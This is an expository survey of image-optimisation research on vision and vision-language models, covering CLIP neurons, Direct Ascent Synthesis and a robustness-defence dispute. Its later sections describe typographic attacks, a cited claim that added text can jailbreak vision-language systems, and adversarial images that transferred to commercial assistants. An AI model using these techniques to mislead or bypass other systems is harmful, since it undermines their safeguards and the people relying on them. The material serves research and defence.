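Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the search for a maximum is itself part of the problem. They group MACO with VITAL, a 2025 method by Gorgun and colleagues that guides the optimisation with statistics of real photographs' activations, much as texture synthesis matches the statistics of a sample. Both still produce an extreme image, which may be unlike anything that usually activates the feature. Zhou and colleagues instead want typical examples from the distribution

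q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of x as a natural image, s(x) is the activation of the feature, and β sets how much the activation counts. Suppose one image is 100 times as probable as another, but the second image's activation is higher by 5. With β = 1, the exponential factor is about 148 times as large for the second image, which makes it about 1.5 times as probable as the first. With β = 0, the activation has no effect and the result is an ordinary natural image. Of all distributions with the same average activation, the weighted distribution is the closest to p, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

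Their method, EnergyDPS, takes p from a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the program estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the feature's activation, and moves the unfinished image slightly in that direction. The diffusion model and the network under study both stay fixed.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 random sparse autoencoder features of DINOv3, an image network trained without labels. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models then rated how clearly each set of four images showed a common idea, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made them. The people's average rating was 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a generator activate the feature. The two AI models also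 preferred EnergyDPS, and the raters' descriptions of its images agreed slightly more.

A clear common idea in the images may still be the wrong one. The raters did not predict any activations, and the ratings did not include sets of real photographs. The diffusion model may also add details of its own, as the generators of 2016 could. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a second goal that rewarded images for matching a written phrase, and made it progressively stronger. The subject of the images changed completely while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, so very different images can activate the feature about equally. They propose using natural images to decide what the activation leaves open, and accept that this may hide unnatural patterns that are important to how the network works.

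### A stimulus stronger than a photograph

Images outside the natural range raise a further problem when a network stands in for something else, such as the brain. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimised images through TRIBE v2, a network that predicts brain activity measured by functional MRI. It receives its visual input from V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, and predicts the activity at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. Both networks stayed frozen. For each of seven visual areas, the loss was

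−(mean prediction in the area) + (mean prediction elsewhere) + 0.001 × ‖S‖²

where S is the list of Fourier coefficients. The second term discourages images that raise the predictions everywhere. There was no generator that could have supplied faces or scenes of its own.

The images broadly agreed with what neuroscientists know about these areas. Images for the early visual areas contained small edges and swirls, and the patterns were larger for later areas. Images for an area that responds to motion contained streaks, even though the images were still. All five images for the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, contained facial features. But images for an area that responds to places showed only straight lines, and Bladon and Bent did not claim to see scenes in them.

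They then compared the optimised face image with other inputs. The predictions are in roughly standardised units, where zero is the average.

| Image | Predicted activity in the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The optimised image had about four times the effect of the photograph. Bladon and Bent call it a super-stimulus that exceeds anything in the natural range. One photograph does not establish this, because other photographs of faces might have a much larger effect. The drawing and the photograph were only meant to give a sense of scale. A fair test would search a large collection for the strongest natural image.

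No one measured the brain's response to the optimised image either. The high predicted response could mean that the face area responds more strongly to exaggerated faces, or that the two networks respond to patterns that the brain would not. Some evidence supports the second possibility. When the researchers allowed colour, the predicted response barely changed, from 0.339 to 0.343, but a fine, tinted texture appeared over the face. They attributed this texture to the same kind of pattern as in adversarial examples. The image with the highest predicted response was also not the most face-like.

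The facial features still suggest that TRIBE v2 learned from the brain recordings that this area responds to faces, since nobody had built that fact into the model. The size of the predicted response is much weaker evidence, because it comes from images unlike any the networks were trained on. Bladon and Bent propose showing the optimised images to people, or comparing them with recorded responses to natural images, before drawing conclusions about the brain.

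## Image optimisation through models that join vision and language, from 2021

Before 2021, people mostly optimised an image towards a class from a fixed list, a unit inside the network, or the activations of another image. With CLIP, a model OpenAI announced in January 2021, the target can also be a written sentence.

### A sentence as the target

CLIP consists of two networks. One converts an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other converts a piece of text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on pictures and captions from the internet, so that a picture and its own caption get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two:

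score(I, T) = (v · u) / (‖v‖ ‖u‖)

where v is the vector of image I and u is the vector of text T. If an image has the vector (3, 4), a sentence with the vector (1, 0) scores 0.6 and a sentence with the vector (0, 2) scores 0.8. CLIP therefore matches the image to the second sentence.

To make an image for a sentence, a program computes the sentence's vector u once, then changes the pixels to raise the image's score for that sentence, keeping both of CLIP's networks frozen. An ordinary classifier computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of its last activations, using weights learned for that class. CLIP uses the sentence's vector in place of those weights, so every new sentence acts as a new class without further training.

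Optimising the pixels alone still leads to noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) point out in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that changes that raise the score are generally easy to find but mean nothing to a person. The first popular remedy was to optimise a generator's code instead of the pixels. According to Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, the release of CLIP set off a series of such experiments, and one program, VQGAN-CLIP, became widely used for art. This is the 2016 method of Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, except that the target is a sentence instead of a unit's activation. As with that method, it is unclear which details come from the generator.

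### Units that respond to pictures and words

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied individual units in CLIP's image network, mainly in a mid-sized version based on ResNet-50. For each unit, they examined optimised images, the real images that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when displayed as pictures.

Some units responded to an idea in almost any form. One responded to photographs of spiders, Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". By comparison, a unit in GoogLeNet that detects human faces hardly responded to drawings of faces or to text.

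Goh and colleagues checked 50 units from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% of them interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% responded to several different things, each clear, and 6% remained unexplained. These are the researchers' own judgements. Unlike Borowski and colleagues, they did not ask participants to predict how a unit would respond to new images.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" (2021) tested one unit more thoroughly, using about 650 hand-labelled images that activated it to different degrees. Among images more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% had to do with Donald Trump, while people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, activated the unit more weakly. This is better evidence than an optimised image alone because it covers the whole range of activations, not just the extreme.

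Goh and colleagues made their discovery using both optimised images and real ones. In the article's list of contributions, they credit the search through real images with finding the original Spider-Man unit. They also found it hard to make feature visualisation work on the largest CLIP models, and could not identify why.

Studying one unit at a time also has limits. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a post that accompanied the article, reports that CLIP can often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no unit for the city. They suspected that a combination of units holds the information. A later paper, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced each unit's influence through the subsequent layers to the output. Each unit had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, but often stood for several unrelated things, such as ships and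 cars. The researchers used these overlaps to generate many pictures that mislead CLIP by including things it wrongly associates with another class.

### Written labels that change the answer

If a unit responds to both an object and its name, writing the name on a picture can have the same effect as adding the object. OpenAI describes a unit that responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", and activating it made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. In an example from Goh and colleagues, a photograph of a meerkat had the word "iPod" written across it eight times, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

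The researchers called these typographic attacks. The attacks also worked with handwritten text in real photographs, so an attacker needs pen and paper but no access to the network. The change is large and easy to see, as in adversarial camouflage, but a person who reads the label still recognises the animal.

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. When the team found that it used text to classify images, he proposed researching attacks that use written words, and Chelsea Voss confirmed that they worked. Studying CLIP's units explained why written words had so much influence, but neither finding nor carrying out the attack required gradient ascent.

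*Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) describes CLIP models as still vulnerable to misleading text in images, although people now use them in medicine, remote sensing and content moderation. Added text can also make image generators produce harmful pictures, and it can jailbreak systems that combine images and language, bypassing the limits their developers set. The paper's defence improves robustness by up to 22.06% on a 100-class version of ImageNet with misleading text added.

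### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker wanted to turn CLIP into an image generator without training anything. Their method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, represents an image as a sum of components P_r at different resolutions, from a single colour (1 by 1) to full detail (224 by 224):

I = ½ + ½ tanh(sum of all P_r, each enlarged to full size)

The tanh function squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so every pixel stays between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a medium grey of 0.5, a sum of 1 gives 0.88, and a sum of 3 gives almost 1. The procedure is as follows:

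1. Enlarge all the components, add them up and squash the result.
2. Make 32 copies of the image. Shift each one at random by up to 56 pixels horizontally and vertically, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.
3. Run the copies through up to three CLIP models and compute their scores for the target sentence.
4. Average the gradients of the scores with respect to every component, and change all the components at once.
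5. Repeat these steps 100 times.

The program works on a slightly larger image, 336 by 336 pixels, so that no shift runs past the edge, and crops it to the centre at the end. The whole process takes seconds on one graphics processor. Fort and Whitaker found that using three CLIP models improved the images only slightly.

Summing components of different resolutions changes how quickly different patterns grow, as the Fourier variables of 2017 did. It doesn't restrict the possible images, because the full-resolution component could produce any image on its own. Each pixel of a coarse component affects many positions in the image, so it receives the sum of their gradients. The 1 by 1 component sums the gradients from all 50,176 positions, so broad changes grow far faster than fine ones.

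The target can also combine several sentences with different weights. Fort and Whitaker often gave the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight, such as −0.3, because otherwise the images tended to spell out the requested subject. The optimisation was in effect producing a typographic attack, in which writing a word in an image raises CLIP's score for the thing it names.

### From noise to a recognisable picture

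Fort and Lakshminarayanan had already tried the same components on CLIP in 2024. They showed the effect of each part of the method using one prompt, which asked for a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge. Optimising a single full-resolution image gave pure noise. Adding random noise at each step produced a hint of structure, and adding random shifts as well produced recognisable shapes of buildings. Adding all the resolutions then gave a clear picture. In Fort and Whitaker's three-stage comparison, random changes and several CLIP models began to give the image some structure, but it also became coherent only with the components at many resolutions.

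Both comparisons add the parts in a fixed order, so they do not show the effect of each part on its own. Fort and Whitaker did report that neither the random changes nor the components were enough alone.

Fort and Whitaker also measured how the power of the waves in their images depends on frequency. In natural photographs, power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency. The generated images followed the same rule, which they took as evidence that the method leads to natural solutions.

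This is weaker evidence than it seems, because noise can have the same spectrum. The choice of variables may also produce that spectrum automatically. A wave with f light bands across the image needs a component at least 2f pixels wide. Each pixel of a component r pixels wide collects the gradient from about (224/r)² positions. The sum of (224/r)² over every r from 2f to 224 is roughly proportional to 1/f, except at the highest frequencies. If the gradient from CLIP were equally strong at every frequency, the height of the waves would therefore fall as 1/f and their power as 1/f², whatever the picture showed. MACO likewise fixes the strength of every wave at its average in natural images, and still depends on the network to arrange the waves into an object.

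The objects in the images are stronger evidence for Fort and Whitaker's main claim, that a model trained only to match pictures and captions contains much of the information needed to generate pictures. Unlike a generator trained on photographs, a sum of enlarged grids contains no information about Cambridge or volcanoes, so those details must come from CLIP. Another test used the vector of an existing image as the target. CLIP had reduced that image from 150,528 numbers to 512, yet the new images reproduced its main objects, colours and layout, with different fine detail each time.

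Using an image as the target also gives a kind of style transfer. The program starts from a photograph and changes it so that its vector moves closer to that of a second picture. The result keeps the photograph's structure but takes on some of the second picture's content as well as its style, because a single vector represents both content and style.

Fort and Whitaker also ran Gatys and colleagues' style transfer with the new variables in place of raw pixels. They found that the results were more pleasing, had fewer fine artefacts and took fewer steps, but called the comparison "somewhat subjective". Nearly all their evidence is similarly subjective. They showed many pictures, including four runs for each of two prompts, but the quality varied between runs and prompts, and some CLIP models made particularly bad generators for no obvious reason. They also acknowledged having no complete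 theory of why optimising at several resolutions avoids adversarial patterns.

### Comparing words and pictures layer by layer

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) used Direct Ascent Synthesis to study vision-language models, language models that also accept images. In the type they studied, a separate vision network turns an image into a sequence of vectors, one for each patch, and the language model processes these together with the vectors for words. Earlier studies had concluded that the vectors for a picture and for the word describing it become similar only in the middle and late layers of the language model.

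To get a direction for a word such as "Jupiter", the researchers recorded its activations at one layer and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Without this step, the similarity would mostly reflect what all words have in common. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting (10, 0) from both, they point in opposite directions. The researchers also subtracted the activations for a plain grey image from those for each patch, then averaged the results across patches, giving more weight to patches near the centre and to those that already resembled the word.

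They started from a grey image of 448 by 448 pixels and optimised it for 600 steps so that its average pointed in the same direction as the word. If the resulting image shows Jupiter, the word and the picture must have something in common at that layer. Failure to produce Jupiter doesn't rule this out, because the optimisation itself may have failed.

Wybitul and colleagues did this for more than 100 words and phrases at seven of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B. They then asked GPT-5, which was not used in the optimisation, what each image showed. It answered ten times per image, and a smaller model checked whether the answers named the right thing. In the main test, the question included the category, as in "What animal is in the image?"

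At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals, 70% of the seasons, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. Recognition fell sharply at layers 15 and 20 for nearly every category where it had been high, then recovered to about 15% to 25% at layers 25 and 30 for animals, celebrations and cities. Recognition of famous people and nationalities failed at every layer.

The hint about the category matters a great deal. Without it, only animals were reliably recognisable, at about 45% in layers 1 and 5. The seasons are a weak test because a random guess among four is right a quarter of the time. With only ten animals, small differences in score mean little. In the last two layers, animals scored higher without the hint (35% to 40%) than with it, which is hard to explain as a real effect.

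Many of the images, even at layer 1, contained the written word instead of a picture of the thing, though Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many. They took the written words as a sign that the model connects three forms of a concept (the word, a picture of the thing and a picture of the word). But this also means that some of the images counted as successes don't show what the thing looks like.

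The drop in the middle layers seems specific to Gemma, since it did not occur in InternVL 3 8B, which the researchers tested on animals. They also compared the directions for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of random noise. In Gemma's middle layers, both directions were closer to the noise than to any photograph. Raising an image's similarity to these directions can therefore lead away from pictures of fruit, so the failure to produce a recognisable image does not mean the layer has lost the concept.

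The results are good evidence that some words and pictures match earlier in the model than people had thought. However, "layer one" is the first layer of the language model, and the image has already passed through a complete vision network by then. Many of the images that GPT-5 recognised would also be hard for people to recognise, so the method is not yet a dependable way to look inside a model.

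### Images that mislead other models

An attacker who has a model's weights can use its gradient to optimise an image against it. Fort and Whitaker write that small, targeted pixel changes that fool CLIP are easy to find, and that no solution has yet emerged for large models. Without the weights, an attacker has to optimise the image on other models and hope that it also fools the target.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that images made at several resolutions transferred to GPT-4, Gemini Advanced, Claude 3 and Bing AI, whose weights were not public. The models identified an image of a turtle as a cannon, and one of Stephen Hawking as the singer Rick Astley in a music video. Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented this as a counterexample to a 2024 finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that such attacks did not transfer. These few examples show that transfer is possible but not how often it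 happens, and they cover only systems available in 2024.

Transfer also does not always mean that a model is wrong. The same method changed the face in a painting of Isaac Newton so that GPT-4o and Gemini Advanced recognised Albert Einstein, as did people. Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered this the ideal outcome, because a change that alters a model's answer should also alter a person's.

The experiments on Gemma measured transfer to a newer model more systematically. Without any hint, GPT-5 recognised about 45% of the animal images made through layer 1, although the researchers had used only Gemma's weights to make them. But these images started from grey and could change without limit. An attacker who has to keep a photograph looking the same has a harder task, so the figure is not an estimate of how often attacks on GPT-5 would succeed.

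### A defence that uses several resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) mainly aimed to make a classifier more robust without adversarial training. Their defence turns each 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR image into four versions, with resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds random noise, shifts and small changes of contrast and colour to each version, and feeds all four to the classifier together. They compared this to the human eye, which constantly makes small movements and so receives many slightly different views.

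The second part uses the inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer of a ResNet-152. When an attack made the final layer label a dog as a car, the classifiers on most earlier layers still detected a dog. This agrees with Ganeshan and colleagues' finding that much of the original photograph survives an ordinary attack. Combining the layers' predictions should therefore help, provided that one badly fooled layer cannot override the rest.

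Suppose that three classifiers give the following scores, and an attacker has pushed the first to an extreme.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Second classifier | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Third classifier | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The truck has the highest average score, 10.7, against 3.7 for the cat. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's method, CrossMax, first subtracts the highest score in each row from every score in that row, then subtracts the highest resulting score in each column from every score in that column. It takes the median of each column, which gives 0 for the cat, −2 for the dog and −3 for the truck. When CrossMax combines layers of one network, it uses one of the highest scores for each class instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate.

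Their strongest version without adversarial training combined three such networks. Under a standard set of attacks that changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps, it was 71.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best entries on RobustBench at the time scored 73.7% and 42.7%. The tests used only 128 images for CIFAR-10 and 512 for CIFAR-100, because the attacks were slow.

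Simple gradient attacks also produced recognisable pictures when allowed to change the image much more. One turned a pear into two apples by adding an edge down the middle, and another turned a white cloud into a snowy mountain. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial images usually make sense to people will also be robust.

### The dispute over the defence

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), by Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, disputed the new defence's robustness. A defence masks its gradients when it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, if a network rounded every pixel to the nearest tenth, its gradient would be zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack would fail, but a small change to the image could still alter the label. Zhang and colleagues argued that the new defence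 masked its gradients, and they designed an attack to get around the masking. The first version of their paper reported that accuracy fell almost to zero.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explained an error in that version. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round limited its changes to 8 brightness steps from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. In the two-pixel network with a limit of 0.05, the first round would move (0.5, 0.2) to (0.45, 0.25), and the second would move it to (0.40, 0.30), twice the permitted distance from the original. Fort found changes of about 16 brightness steps after two rounds and 31 after four, with a possible maximum of 160. Some of the attacked images were visibly noisy.

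Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake in December 2024 and, in the corrected version of their paper, credited Fort with finding it. The corrected attack still had most of the original's effect.

| Evaluation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence before the new attack, as given by Zhang and colleagues | 62% | 48% |
| Defence under the corrected attack | 11% | 14% |
| Fort's own attack on a stronger version of the defence | – | Above 20% (preliminary) |

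Fort was replying to the first version of the paper, not the corrected one. He argued that the defence keeps meaningful robustness, and that Zhang and colleagues had attacked a simplified demonstration model, whereas he used all 54 layers of a ResNet-152. The last two rows are therefore not directly comparable. An attack also gives only an upper limit on robustness, because a better one might succeed more often. Even so, Fort accepted that the defence is somewhat vulnerable to attacks designed for it. Neither side's later figures support the original claim that it beats the best adversarially trained networks.

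Fort also questioned what counts as a successful attack. In a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people chose "road" for an altered image of a house and "mountain" for an altered image of the sea, as the classifier had. If people see a road, the classifier's answer is arguably right, and counting it as an error understates how well the defence works.

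This is a reasonable objection to the usual limit of 8 brightness steps, and it fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that limited changes made with robust networks can alter what people see. But two small images and a short list of answers are not enough to show how often this happens. To restore the original 48%, people would have to agree with the classifier on a large share of the successful attacks, and Fort gave no count of such cases.

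The corrected results also weaken the idea that recognisable adversarial images are a sign of robustness. Tsipras and colleagues had found that robust networks have meaningful gradients, but a network with meaningful gradients is not necessarily robust. The multi-resolution classifier produced convincing apples and mountains under a simple attack that was allowed to make large changes to the image. An attack designed for this classifier could still change most of its answers within a limit of 8 brightness steps.
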